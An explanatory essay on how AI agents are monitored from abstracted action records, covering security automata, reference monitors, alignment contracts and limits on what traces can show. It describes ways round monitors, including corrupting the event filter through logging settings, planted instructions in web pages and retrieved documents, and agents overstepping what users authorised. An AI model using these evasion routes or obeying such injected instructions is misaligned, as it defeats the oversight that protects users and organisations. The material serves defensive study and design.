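# Monitoring AI agents through abstracted events, without access to their internal state

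## What the monitor sees and what it is asked to do

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it choose and carry out actions through tools. An agent that can read files and send email can answer somebody's correspondence, and one with a command line can do much of what a person could at the same keyboard. Organisations that run agents therefore look for ways to catch harmful actions before they take effect. One way is to put a separate program, called a monitor, between the agent and the things it acts on. The monitor receives a record of the agent's actions, often much simplified, but has no access to the computation inside the model. It allows or blocks each action based on that record.

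Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has run a monitor of this kind by default on the Pro, Max and Team plans since August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the monitor, itself a language model, receives the user's messages and the agent's requests to use tools. Anthropic removes the agent's own commentary so that the agent cannot talk the monitor into a bad decision. It also removes whatever the tools return, because a web page or file could contain hostile instructions. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel a job under a number that the user never mentioned, the monitor cannot tell whether the agent found the number in a query or made it up.

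### From request to action

Anthropic's developer page *How tool use works* describes how an agent acts. The model produces a tool call, which is a structured request that specifies one operation and its arguments, such as a file path. The surrounding software runs the operation and returns the result to the model, which then makes another request or finishes. In each round, a monitor can act after the model makes the request and before the software runs the operation.

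Some tools do not let a monitor block a call before it runs. Web search and code execution run on Anthropic's own servers, and the operation has usually finished by the time the customer's software is notified, so a monitor in that software can log the call but cannot prevent it. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, distinguishes events that only report activity from events for which the software holds the operation until the monitor responds. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026), the monitor suspends the call, works out the state that the call would produce, and tests that state against the policy. It then either lets the call run or discards the projected state and sends the agent an explanation, so that the agent can try something else.

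What a monitor can record depends on where it sits. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) identifies exactly three places. A hook inside the agent's own software has access to the most information, since it can read the software's state as well as the call, but each framework needs its own adapter. An interposer on the protocol between the agent and its tools receives calls and results as structured messages, whatever the framework. A proxy on the network path to the model provider is the most portable, but it has to reconstruct the calls from raw traffic and may be unable to tell which of several agents made them. *Mandato* (2026) puts the monitor on the tool protocol. The agent connects to a proxy as if it were the tool server, and the real servers accept connections only from the proxy.

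A monitor can also watch system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. This helps because the text of a shell command may reveal little. A command to run a Python script, for example, does not list the files the script will open, but the script has to open them through system calls, and *ClawLess* (2026) checks the agent there. However, a system call such as "read" may need different permissions depending on its arguments, so the monitor must first work out which file the call concerns. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each command in a disposable layer over the filesystem and watches its system calls. It translates the calls into a small vocabulary of actions, such as read, copy and uploadNet, and commits the changes only if the policy permits them.

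### One run of an office agent

Suppose a company gives an office agent three tools, for reading files, sending email and running shell commands, and sets one policy, that no customer data may leave the company. An employee asks the agent to send Dana, the company's outside accountant, a short note on how the third quarter went. The run goes as follows.

1. The model reasons, in text that nobody else sees, that the sales folder probably holds the figures.
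2. It requests a read of `sales/q3.csv`. The software returns 412 rows, each with a customer's name, address and spending.
3. The model reasons that an accountant will want to see the largest accounts.
4. It requests a shell command that sorts the rows and writes the top ten to `summary.txt`. The command succeeds and returns nothing.
5. It requests an email to Dana's address at the accounting firm, with two paragraphs of text and `summary.txt` attached. The mail server accepts it.
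6. It tells the employee that the note has gone.

An outside firm now has ten customers' names and addresses. The run shows no sign of malice and fits what Anthropic calls overeager behaviour, in which an agent understands the goal but takes initiative beyond what the user would approve.

The six steps together, with the reasoning and all 412 rows, make up the *execution*: everything that happens in one run of the agent, recorded or not. The monitor receives *events*, each of them an entry that stands for something the agent did or is about to do. An event may thus stand for an attempt that the monitor goes on to refuse, and Ferrando keeps the two apart for that reason: a blocked email belongs in the history of attempts but not among the completed effects. The events of one execution, in the order in which the monitor sees them, form its *trace*. Here the monitor might receive this:

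`FileRead, Send`

The *abstraction* is the rule that turns the execution into the trace. It can drop events, drop fields or merge different actions under one name, and here it has done all of these. The trace no longer contains

- the shell command in step 4, because this rule passes on only file reads and emails;
- the path of the file, or any of its rows;
- the recipient, text and attachment of the email;
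- any difference between mail to an outside firm and mail to the next desk, since both become Send;
- the link between the two events, which is that the attachment came out of the file;
- the employee's request, against which somebody could judge whether Dana needed customers' names at all.

Steps 1 and 3, by contrast, are missing because they were part of the model's *internal state*, meaning its activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs) and its unpublished reasoning. They were not actions, so no rule for recording actions would have kept them.

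Working systems usually keep more than two bare words. *VIGIL* (2026) turns each call into one event. It keeps the arguments' names, so that a policy can refer to the file that a step read, but retains the output only in a bounded form. Ferrando's events carry an identifier, a source, a kind, a timestamp and an open-ended set of data, from which each monitor receives its own selection. Adding detail to events does not make up for missing ones. *VIGIL* treats the trace as a closed world, in which anything absent from the trace did not happen, and this is safe only if the record is complete. In the office run, it would lead to the false conclusion that the agent ran no shell command.

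### Soundness and transparency

A *policy* is a rule that says which behaviour is acceptable. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) defines a security policy more exactly, as a predicate on sets of executions, which is true or false of all the runs a system can produce, taken together. The office policy concerns customer data and the company's boundary, and neither appears in `FileRead, Send`. The monitor therefore has to enforce a substitute that it can evaluate, such as Schneider's own example, a rule that forbids any Send after a FileRead. A machine with two states can enforce this rule. It starts in "no file read" and moves to "file read" at the first FileRead. In that second state it has no permitted move for a Send, so it rejects any Send.

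In the run above, this rule stops the email to Dana. A good rule should give the monitor both *soundness*, meaning it lets no violation through, and *transparency*, meaning it does not interfere with compliant executions. This rule fails on transparency because if another employee asks the agent to look up the canteen menu and mail it to a colleague, the trace is again `FileRead, Send`, and the monitor blocks the email although no customer data was involved. It also fails on soundness, since the agent could upload the sales file with a shell command, which this trace omits, or mail out a customer's address that an employee pasted into the request, without reading any file.

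Either standard is easy to meet if one gives up the other. Schneider points out that a monitor enforcing a stricter policy than necessary also enforces the necessary one, and that the strictest such policy allows no executions at all. A monitor that allows everything is perfectly transparent. Much also depends on what a monitor can do when it detects a violation. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) analysed monitors that can halt the program, suppress a single action or insert extra ones. In the office, suppressing one email would leave the rest of the employee's task intact.

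Deployed monitors both block harmless actions and miss harmful ones. In Anthropic's first published evaluation, the Claude Code monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by the company's own staff. It let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped what the user authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic's staff examined, the monitor had identified the danger but misjudged whether something the user said amounted to consent. The limited record does not seem to have been the main cause, since adding the agent's messages and the tool results to it made performance on these cases worse. In a later Anthropic study with a different set of dangerous commands, the monitor missed 11%, while human testers missed about 86%.

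### The reference monitor and complete mediation

The theory behind these monitors comes from the time-sharing computers of the early 1970s. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported on a problem that the US Air Force could not solve with commercially available computers. According to the study's second volume, earlier computers had served one user at a time, and operators could isolate each job. Newer ones held several users' programs in memory at once, and only the operating system kept them apart. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances, or none, to share these computers. Anderson's panel worried most about a malicious user with legitimate access who writes a program to subvert the operating system.

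The panel proposed the *reference monitor*, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the user is allowed to do. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism.

1. It must be tamper-proof. If a user can alter it, its checks are worthless.
2. It must always be invoked. If some programs run without the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to satisfy the requirements themselves.
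3. It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases, and nobody has a basis for certifying the system.

Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a sort of reference monitoring. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system itself did not qualify as the monitor either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse, and testers had already broken into it several times.

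Builders of agent monitors have adopted the term "reference monitor", some with more justification than others. The monitor in *Kairos* (2026) sits on the host machine where data enters and leaves, and the design routes every event through it, but it is only assumed to be tamper-proof and small. A monitor that consists of a large language model, like the one in Claude Code, is hard to reconcile with the requirement that a reference monitor be small.

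Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, addressed a more general sharing problem, in which many people use one system but should not all have the same authority. At an airline, for example, a boarding agent may print the passenger list for a flight, but a reservation agent may not. One of their eight design principles is *complete mediation*: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They applied this to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, and noted that it requires a foolproof way to identify who is making each request. They also advised suspicion of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the system may then keep allowing access after the authority for it has been withdrawn.

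Users create a remembered permission when they click "don't ask again". Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either done this for shell commands or turned off permission prompts entirely. By June 2026, about 43% of active command-line users had standing rules that let the agent run interpreters such as Python freely, which in practice permits almost anything. The automatic monitor now ignores such broad rules and keeps the narrow ones.

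Sistla and colleagues give an example of how even a narrow remembered permission can go wrong. An agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside site, overwrites the report with a confidential inventory, then issues the same upload command again. A permission remembered from the first upload would allow the second. Nobody's authority has changed, but the permission is out of date because the file's contents are different.

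Complete mediation alone would not have protected the ten customers, even if every action had reached the monitor, which is far from certain in practice. The agent was authorized to read the sales file and to send email, so checking each access against a list would have allowed both. The breach was the transfer of information from the file to email. Saltzer and Schroeder called controlling information after its release "putting strings on information", and found in 1975 that few computer systems attempted it and that their mechanisms were incomplete.

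Views differ on how much a monitor needs to see beyond a record such as `FileRead, Send`. One view is that watching actions is enough, because an agent can do harm only by acting, and a monitor that checks every action can stop the harm. Others want the record to include provenance, meaning where each piece of data came from and what influenced it, because the same email can be harmless or a breach depending on where its contents came from. A third view is that some policies cannot be checked from one run, however full the record, because they concern how that run compares with others the agent might have produced. Some argue that the monitor must look inside the model, because identical series of actions may have different aims behind them.

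## The case that watching actions is enough

The core argument for watching actions alone is that harm requires an action. A model that reasons about stealing a customer list but does nothing has harmed nobody. The list leaves the company only when a program opens the file and sends its contents somewhere, and a monitor can check both steps. If the monitor makes the right decision about every action, it doesn't matter whether the agent was malicious, confused or misled by a web page, and nobody needs to understand how the model thinks.

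Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue on these grounds that training a model to refuse puts the protection in the wrong place. A chatbot's harm is in its text, which it can learn to withhold, but whether an agent's action is harmful depends on how the authority it uses compares with what the user granted. They describe a model trained to reject planted instructions, which rejected over 90% of attacks on a standard benchmark. When a retrieved document contained an instruction to "demonstrate" account deletion by removing user 7731, the model did so, and it complied with 78% of such attacks. The same model without the training refused. They also cite a study in which leading models, with no attacker involved, used only the authority the task needed in under 15% of requests, partly because the more powerful tools required fewer arguments.

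They propose a reference monitor at the point where the agent calls its tools. It keeps a record of what the user has permitted and checks each call against it. They go too far in claiming that these permissions are absent from the model's input, since an operator could write them into the prompt. But a model that has read its limits may still overstep them, and the monitor's check works whether or not the model complies.

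David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026) reach a similar position in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* by considering agents that test websites for weaknesses. Such an agent has to carry out attacks, and an attack that is legitimate against a paying client would be a crime against anyone else. The site under test may also contain text written to hijack the agent. They conclude that a monitor should judge the network request or file access itself rather than the model's intent, which "is not the right enforcement object".

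### Which policies a monitor of actions can enforce

Schneider worked out the limits of this approach for any mechanism that watches the steps of a running program and stops the program when the next step would break the policy. The steps can be anything from memory accesses to method calls, so tool calls qualify, and *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) places the guardrails of AI agents in the same class. By definition, a monitor in this class has only the steps of the current run so far. It cannot predict later steps or tell what the program would have done in a different run. A compiler falls outside the class because it reads the whole program and can infer properties of all its possible runs.

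Three conditions follow from this ignorance. Write σ for an execution, finite or infinite, and A(σ) for the statement that σ is acceptable.

1. The policy must judge executions singly. A set of executions satisfies the policy if and only if A(σ) holds for every σ in the set. The monitor has one run in front of it, so it cannot apply a rule that depends on what happens in others, as some rules about the flow of information do.
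2. The policy must be prefix-closed, meaning that if a run is acceptable, so is every shorter run with which it begins. Equivalently, if A(τ) fails for a finite run τ, it also fails for τ followed by anything at all. Suppose the office required its agent to delete every temporary copy of customer data. The run would break this rule from the moment the agent wrote `summary.txt` until it deleted the file. The monitor could not allow the writing and hope for the deletion, because the agent might stop in between.
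3. Every violation must occur at a finite point. If A(σ) fails, then A already fails for the first *i* steps of σ, for some number *i*. A monitor that rejects a run has to do it at some moment. Take the rule that the agent must eventually answer the employee, and count a run as acceptable while the answer is still pending. Only a run that goes on forever without an answer breaks the rule, and at no moment in that run can the monitor know that the answer will never come.

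When a run violates a policy of this kind, it does so at a finite point, so some opening stretch of the run is already unacceptable. Because the policy is prefix-closed, no continuation of that stretch is acceptable either. Computer scientists call a policy a *safety property* if every violation happens at a definite moment and nothing that follows can undo it. Schneider's theorem is that no monitor in this class can enforce a policy that is not a safety property.

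Access control is a safety property because the violation occurs when somebody attempts a forbidden operation. In Schneider's example from electronic commerce, a monitor can enforce the rule that a seller may do nothing except deliver once a customer has paid, but it cannot enforce the closely related rule that payment guarantees delivery, because the seller can break that rule by doing nothing.

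The converse of the theorem is false, because monitors can't enforce every safety property. For example, a monitor can't enforce a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource, because time keeps passing even if the monitor stops the program.

Agent monitors have the same limits. Sistla and colleagues acknowledge that theirs enforces only prefix-closed safety properties of single runs. InfoQ (2026) lists rules about what must eventually happen as a planned feature of Dogwood, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) policy language for agents. A monitor that can only allow or block actions cannot enforce such rules exactly. David and colleagues note that monitors that can also insert their own actions can enforce some policies that are not safety properties.

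### A security automaton for the office agent

Schneider specifies safety properties with what he calls a *security automaton*. It has a set of states, a set of initial states, a set of input symbols (here, events) and a transition function, which gives the states the automaton can move to from a given state on a given symbol. Since there may be several such states, the automaton keeps track of a set of current states. On each symbol, it replaces this set with all the states it can reach from the current ones. If it can reach none, it rejects the input.

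The two-state machine for the rule against any Send after a FileRead is a small security automaton. With *nfr* for its initial state, "no file read", and *fr* for "file read", it has three transitions:

- from *nfr* to *nfr*, on any event except FileRead;
- from *nfr* to *fr*, on FileRead;
- from *fr* to *fr*, on any event except Send.

The monitor runs the automaton alongside the agent and feeds it each action before the action takes effect. Suppose that in the office run the monitor receives the shell command as well as the file read and the email.

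| The agent is about to | Event | States before | States after | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| read `sales/q3.csv` | FileRead | {*nfr*} | {*fr*} | allow |
| write the top ten rows to `summary.txt` | Shell | {*fr*} | {*fr*} | allow |
| email Dana | Send | {*fr*} | { } | reject |

The shell command does not change the automaton's state, so for this rule and this run the monitor would have made the same decision about the email without observing the command. Schneider's monitor ends the whole run when it rejects the email. Many agent monitors instead block only the rejected action and let the agent try something else. According to Schneider, letting a monitor choose between these responses does not change which policies it can enforce.

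Two states are enough for this rule, but an automaton's state can hold much more information. In Schneider's automaton for access control, the state is the table of who may do what to which object, and it changes whenever somebody grants or withdraws a right. A rule in *Temporal policies*, a page of AWS's documentation for Dogwood, checks whether a sale of the same stock and the same number of shares was approved within the past hour. Other rules can count earlier events or add up values from them, though only within one session. *ActGov* (2026) reduces the agent's history and its proposed call to a finite set of records, and models the agent under its control as a finite state machine. Some safety properties would need memory that grows without limit, but Schneider saw no sign that the security policies of real systems do.

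Monitors of this kind also combine easily. Suppose the office adds another monitor, which allows at most twenty emails per run. An action goes ahead only if neither monitor rejects it, so together they enforce both policies. The new monitor cannot undermine the old one. Whether a run violates a safety property depends only on that run, so ruling out some runs does not turn others into violations. An organisation can therefore split a complicated policy into simple ones and enforce each where its events occur, such as the email limit at the mail server.

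In Sistla and colleagues' policy language, one policy can require another, and if the required policy denies an action, no rule or exception elsewhere can allow it. They proved this in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Mistakes are still possible when policies are combined, and the policy in their experiments had 24 rules and many exemptions. They had a language model write proofs about the whole policy and used Lean to check them, which established seven guarantees for runs of any length. One is that if a run starts without secret data in the agent's context, the text the model works from, no data labelled secret will enter it.

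### Alignment contracts

David and colleagues develop the same approach into a framework for language-model agents. In their running example, a security firm sends an agent to test a client's websites. The client permits at most 10,000 requests to any subdomain of example.com, using only GET and HEAD, the web methods for fetching a page or just its headers. The agent may not access local files or start programs, and it may send reports only to the operator's dashboard.

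The framework represents each attempted effect as an event

e = ⟨σ, p, t, i⟩

where σ (no longer an execution) is the class of effect, p its parameters, t the time and i the identity of the agent. In this example the classes are network access, file access and program execution. The parameters of a network event are the destination, the port, the protocol, the web method and a number of bytes for accounting. They do not include the content of the request, or even the part of the web address after the domain name, so a request for a site's front page and one for its list of users can differ only in their size and time.

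A contract C sets out what the agent may do. Let τ be the trace of events that the monitor has allowed so far. A new event e is *admissible* if it passes five checks.

1. Its target is in scope.
2. The contract allows this class of effect with these parameters.
3. The contract does not explicitly forbid it.
4. For every limited resource r, the cost of e plus the cost of all the events in τ stays within the budget: cost_r(e) + Σ cost_r(e_j) ≤ B(r).
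5. Every flow of data that the event declares goes to a destination that the contract permits for that kind of data.

The monitor can compute all this from the event, the past trace and the contract. It adds admissible events to the trace and denies the rest.

In the example, the agent fetches a page from api.example.com and the headers of another from login.example.com, and the monitor allows both requests. The monitor also allows the agent to request an administration page from api.example.com, but the server replies with a redirect to admin.example-corp.com. The agent tries to follow the redirect, and the monitor denies the request because the new domain is out of scope. Later, a page on the client's site contains hidden instructions to send all findings to evil.com. The agent tries to follow them, and the monitor denies that request too, without detecting the instructions.

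Let P be any finite sequence of events that an agent might propose, and let Run_C(P) be what remains of P after the monitor removes the events it denies under the contract C. The main theorem, soundness, states that Run_C(P) always satisfies C. A trace satisfies a contract when each event is admissible given the ones before it, so the proof can proceed by induction on the length of P. The empty trace satisfies every contract. Suppose the events allowed so far satisfy C, and the agent proposes one more. If the monitor denies it, the trace is unchanged and still satisfies C. If the monitor allows it, the event was admissible given the trace so far, so the longer trace also satisfies C.

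The proof is short because the monitor is built to do exactly what the contract requires. The theorem holds for every P, so it needs no assumption about how the model behaves. A more capable model, or one that an attacker has taken over, can only propose a different sequence P, which the theorem already covers.

Inspecting the agent's tools in advance could not give the same assurance. David and colleagues consider a tool that simulates some computation and attempts a forbidden effect only if the computation finishes. A procedure that could always tell whether a tool will ever attempt a forbidden effect could therefore also tell whether any computation finishes. This is the halting problem, which no procedure can solve in general. The monitor avoids this problem because it only has to detect an attempt when it happens, not predict it.

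Contracts combine much as Schneider's monitors do. The combined contract allows only the targets and effects that both originals allow, forbids whatever either forbids, and uses the lower of the two budgets. A trace that satisfies the combined contract also satisfies both originals, provided they measure budget use and identify data flows in the same way.

### What the guarantee rests on

The theorem concerns sequences of events. To conclude anything from it about a company's files and email, one has to assume that the events correspond to what happens. David and colleagues call this the Effect Observability Assumption: every effect of the kinds in the model corresponds to an event, and the monitor handles the event before the effect occurs. They used Lean to check the theorem, but whoever deploys the monitor has to establish the following by other means:

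- every effect produces a correct event;
- every event reaches the monitor in advance, and the effect cannot go ahead after a denial;
- every event declares all the disclosures that the contract is supposed to control.

Even a well-placed monitor may not meet these conditions. A monitor in the operating system's kernel can check the address a program connects to, but if the connection is encrypted, it cannot distinguish a permitted GET request from a forbidden POST.

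In the office example, a monitor could satisfy the theorem and still let customer data leave the company. Suppose the contract permits email to the accountant but allows customer data to go only to addresses inside the company. When the agent attaches `summary.txt`, the software that produces the events has to recognise the customer data in the file and declare that it is going to Dana. If it does, the event fails the data-flow check and the monitor stops the email. If it doesn't, the event passes the check trivially because it declares no flows. The monitor then allows the email, and the trace satisfies the contract as the theorem guarantees, even though an outside firm receives ten customers' names and addresses.

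Schneider saw the same gap in his own example. The automaton prevents messages from being sent after file reads only if its definition of Send covers every way of sending a message, and some of those ways may be "buried deep within the bowels" of the system. The contract also has to express what the user meant. Li and Zhao's list of unsolved problems begins with how to specify authority for tasks as open-ended as the employee's.

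Those who favour watching actions can answer that every security argument has assumptions, and that theirs are about ordinary software, which engineers can test and repair, whereas the alternative is to trust a model's judgement. Work by Sistla and colleagues partly supports this. Early versions of their component that turns system calls into events had gaps, including hard links, which give one file a second name. The researchers told an agent to get round the monitor and repaired the gaps it exposed. Over three iterations, the agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero. But the test covered only the kinds of action that the monitor was designed to trace.

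The same restriction applies to their main results, which come from recorded runs of programming agents. In runs where the monitor could trace every action, it blocked all 344 attacks and wrongly stopped 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. Claude Code's language-model monitor caught 91.6% of the same attacks and wrongly stopped 9.7% of the harmless runs. Outside that selection, the researchers found that no formal monitor could judge 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other, because judging them required understanding their content. For example, an agent might put malicious code into a file it has permission to edit, and a monitor that receives only reads, writes and copies could not distinguish this from any other edit.

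When the record has too little detail to enforce the policy an organisation wants, the organisation can always enforce a stricter one. The office could forbid all attachments to outside addresses, which would have protected the ten customers but also stopped the agent from sending the accountant an invoice. Sistla and colleagues made a similar choice. Their monitor treats any script that reads one file and then writes another as having passed data between them, even if it did not. Of the monitor's 74 false alarms, 17 arose because a command such as a search of the whole disk had opened files labelled sensitive or secret, whether or not the agent used their contents.

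A monitor can prevent almost any given harm if it observes the actions that would cause the harm in time to stop them, because it can block everything if necessary. How much harmless work it also has to block depends on what the record of the agent's actions leaves out.

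## When an abstracted record is sufficient

A monitor can enforce a policy exactly only if its record distinguishes every acceptable run from every unacceptable one. This holds for any monitor and any policy that applies to each run separately. People who disagree about how much a monitor needs to see therefore disagree about which policies matter and which runs with the same record need different decisions.

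### The same-trace test

Let E be the set of executions that the agent could produce, and let α be the abstraction, so that α(x) is the trace of the execution x. As before, A(x) means that x is acceptable. A monitor is a function that gives each trace one decision, to allow or to block. It enforces the policy exactly if it is both sound and transparent. An exact monitor exists if and only if

for all x and y in E, α(x) = α(y) implies A(x) = A(y).

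To prove this, suppose that E contains an acceptable execution x and an unacceptable execution y with the same trace t. A monitor that allows t lets y through, and one that blocks t interferes with x, so no monitor is exact. Now suppose that E contains no such pair. Then the executions that share a trace are either all acceptable or all unacceptable, and a monitor that allows the traces of acceptable executions and blocks the others is exact.

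The proof applies to any monitor, however capable. A language model that receives `FileRead, Send` can't distinguish a run that mails out the canteen menu from one that mails out ten customers' addresses any better than a two-state machine can, because both runs produce the same record.

Since an execution includes the model's internal state, the test also covers policies under which the same actions may be allowed or forbidden depending on the aim behind them. The same proof works for policies that depend on comparisons between executions, with sets of executions in place of single ones.

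When the test fails, the best sound monitor allows a trace only if every execution in E with that trace is acceptable. No sound monitor can allow more, because every other trace could come from an unacceptable execution in E. Alglave and Cousot (2026) construct this monitor for AI agents in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* and prove that it is exact if and only if situations that look the same always require the same decision. They also prove that a reason for rejecting an action must hold in every situation that matches the observation. The office monitor could therefore report to the employee that it cannot rule out customer data in the email, but not that the email contains customer data.

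This monitor would be useless in the office because the record omits shell commands. Any trace, even an empty one, could come from a run in which the agent uploaded the sales file, so a sound monitor could not allow any run. If the office removes the shell tool, the monitor can safely allow runs that only read files. If the office also keeps customer data out of the agent's files and employees' requests, the monitor can always allow `FileRead, Send` too. These restrictions on the agent make the monitor useful without adding any detail to the record.

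Whether a record is sufficient therefore depends on what the agent can do as well as on the policy. Alglave and Cousot's result likewise holds relative to a set of possible worlds that the system's developers supply, so its guarantee does not cover possibilities they overlook.

The other remedy is to add information to the record. Whenever two situations look alike but need different decisions, at least one added observation must differ between them. Alglave and Cousot show that deciding whether some choice of *k* observation services would be enough is NP-complete, even when all the possible worlds are already listed in a table. This means that no known method is fast on every large case.

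Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling*, reach a similar conclusion about groups of agents that divide a task among themselves. Knowing only which agents interacted is not enough to determine whether the work is sound or whether the right agent did it. For example, a checking agent may receive a draft and send back an approval whether or not it ran any tests. Their auditor may treat two records as equivalent if they differ only in inessential details, such as some timestamps, but the records must agree on who has each piece of work, its status and the evidence for the final result.

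### Deciding before the run is over

The same-trace test compares complete traces, but a monitor has to decide during a run. Suppose the shell tool has been removed and the company's mail server scans every attachment an hour after sending it. A leak produces the trace `FileRead, Send, CustomerDataFound`, while a harmless email produces only `FileRead, Send`. An auditor who reads the complete traces the next day can classify every run correctly, but the monitor has to decide at `Send`, when the two traces are still identical.

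Enforcement during a run therefore needs an online version of the test. If two partial executions have been acceptable so far and have the same trace, and the agent's proposed action in each reaches the monitor as the same event, the policy must permit both actions or neither.

Supervisory control theory has a closely related condition, called *observability*. The theory concerns a supervisor that watches the events in a system, such as a production line, and disables some of them to keep the system within its permitted behaviour. A function called the natural projection, P, erases the events that the supervisor cannot observe and keeps the rest in order. The permitted behaviour is observable if, for any two permitted strings of events s and s′ with P(s) = P(s′), and any controllable event a that could follow both, it includes both sa and s′a or neither. *Observability and Decentralized Control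 of Fuzzy Discrete Event Systems* extends this condition to systems in which a string belongs to the permitted behaviour to some degree between 0 and 1, so one setting for a has to give the right degree after both strings.

*Conditions for Hierarchical Supervisory Control under Partial Observation* (2019) attributes a stronger condition, called *normality*, to Lin and Wonham (1988). Write L for all the strings that the system can produce and K̄ for the permitted ones, including their opening stretches. The permitted behaviour is normal if

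K̄ = P⁻¹[P(K̄)] ∩ L.

The right-hand side contains every possible string that looks like some permitted string, so the equation holds only if all of these strings are permitted too. This is the same-trace test with the natural projection as the abstraction.

The difference between observability and normality matters when a monitor can prevent something it cannot observe. Suppose the office forbids all shell commands and the record omits them. A run with a shell command can produce the same record as a run without one, so the permitted behaviour is not normal. But the office can still enforce the policy by disabling the shell tool from the start, because nobody then needs to know whether a command ran. Observability and normality are equivalent if the monitor observes every event it can prevent and the policy never requires it to prevent any other event.

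Engineers may test such conditions on a simplified model of a system, but the simplification can mislead them. *Supervisory Control under Partial Observation* (2026) examines a safeguard called *observation consistency*, which requires that whenever two strings look alike in the simplified model, the full system contains two corresponding strings that also look alike. Without this safeguard, engineers could find a conflict in the model that a monitor of the real system would never face.

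### A thousand identical records

How much an insufficient record matters depends on how often runs with the same trace differ. Suppose the office agent produces 1,000 runs with the trace `FileRead, Send`, and 20 of them send customer data outside the company. Suppose the office then adds a sensitivity label to each email, and the label is right for 95% of emails that contain customer data and 95% of those that don't.

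| What the monitor blocks | Leaks stopped, of 20 | Legitimate runs stopped, of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| every run | 20 | 980 |
| no run | 0 | 0 |
| 95% of runs, at random | 19 on average | 931 on average |
| runs with the label "sensitive" | 19 | 49 |

The label stops as many leaks as random blocking does while blocking about a twentieth as much legitimate work. Even so, 49 of the 68 runs it stops (72%) are harmless, because harmless runs are much more common than leaks.

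Whether the label is worth using depends on how bad a leak is. If each legitimate run that the monitor stops counts as 1 unit of harm, and each leak that it misses counts as c units, then blocking everything does 980 units of harm, allowing everything does 20c, and following the label does 49 + c. Following the label does the least harm if c is between about 2.6 and 931. A company that regards one leak as worse than a thousand stopped emails would still do better to block everything.

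The label does not make the record sufficient either. One leak is still labelled harmless, so each label covers both acceptable and unacceptable runs, and the best sound monitor would still block all 1,000. An organisation benefits from an imperfect label only if it accepts some violations. The 95% accuracy is also an average over ordinary emails. If an attacker can influence the agent and knows which customer data the label tends to miss, accuracy on the emails that leak data could be much lower.

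### Which events the record can leave out

Recording everything can take a lot of computation. Schneider notes that if the monitor's input included every change in a program's state, the monitor would have to act at every machine instruction. He therefore allows a filter to drop an event if it would leave the automaton's state unchanged. In memory protection, for example, most memory references don't change the automaton's state, and the hardware can pass on only the few that do.

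The office's rule forbids any Send after a FileRead. The filter can therefore drop emails until the agent first reads a file, but it must forward that read. After that, it can drop further reads but must forward emails. It can always drop shell commands. The automaton makes the same decisions with or without the dropped events.

Events that the filter can drop under one rule may matter to another. For example, if a rule limits an agent to twenty emails per run, every email changes the count, so the filter has to forward all of them. If an organisation keeps only the events its current policies need, the record may be insufficient for a later policy.

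Schneider also warns that a program can subvert the monitor by corrupting the filter. Suppose the office agent uses a shell command to edit the logging settings so that the filter drops file reads. The monitor would stay in the state "no file read" and allow the email to Dana, even though the monitor itself was unchanged. The filter therefore needs the same protection from tampering as the monitor.

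An abstraction can also merge different things under one name, but establishing when this is safe is harder. Alglave and Cousot consider a system that derives conclusions from claims by fixed rules. They construct the coarsest permitted merging of claims that leaves the status of chosen conclusions unchanged, whatever facts the system starts from. If each rule has a single premise, a computer can find this merging efficiently. With two premises per rule, even deciding whether one particular merge is safe is coNP-complete, so again no known method is fast on every large case.

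### Order and history

A record can contain every event but not their order. Suppose a logging service delivers the office agent's events in batches without sequence numbers. Schneider's rule allows the agent to send an email before reading a file but not after, and the monitor would receive the same unordered pair of events in either case. The best sound monitor would have to block any run that produces this pair.

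Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, argues that monitors that enforce rules also miss gradual changes in behaviour. When an organisation authorises an agent, it has some pattern of behaviour in mind, which Fernandez represents as a set of traces A₀. Whether a trace belongs to A₀ depends on properties of the whole trace, such as the mix of tools. The enforcement signal g is 1 if any action in the trace breaks a fixed rule and 0 otherwise. Fernandez assumes that g depends only on checks of individual actions, and calls this the Local Observability Assumption.

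The resulting Non-Identifiability Theorem is that g alone does not determine whether a trace belongs to A₀. The proof uses one trace inside A₀ and one outside it, both with g = 0, so any conclusion drawn from g alone would be the same for both. This is the same-trace argument applied to the enforcement signal instead of the trace.

Fernandez illustrates the theorem with a simulated agent that has six tools. In the first 50 of its 300 steps, 72% of its calls go to the two safest tools. In the last 50, that share is 26%, and calls to moderately risky tools have risen from 20% to 70%, but the enforcement signal stays at 0 throughout. The simulation is weak evidence about real monitors because the two forbidden tools were not among the agent's six. The only other limit was ten levels of delegation, and the agent never went beyond one in the first or last 50 steps.

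The theorem's stated conditions, that A₀ contains some traces but not all of them, are also insufficient. If A₀ consisted of exactly the traces without a forbidden action, g would identify it perfectly. The proof works only if A₀ also excludes some traces in which every action is individually permitted. Fernandez includes this assumption in the description of A₀, but it leaves little to prove.

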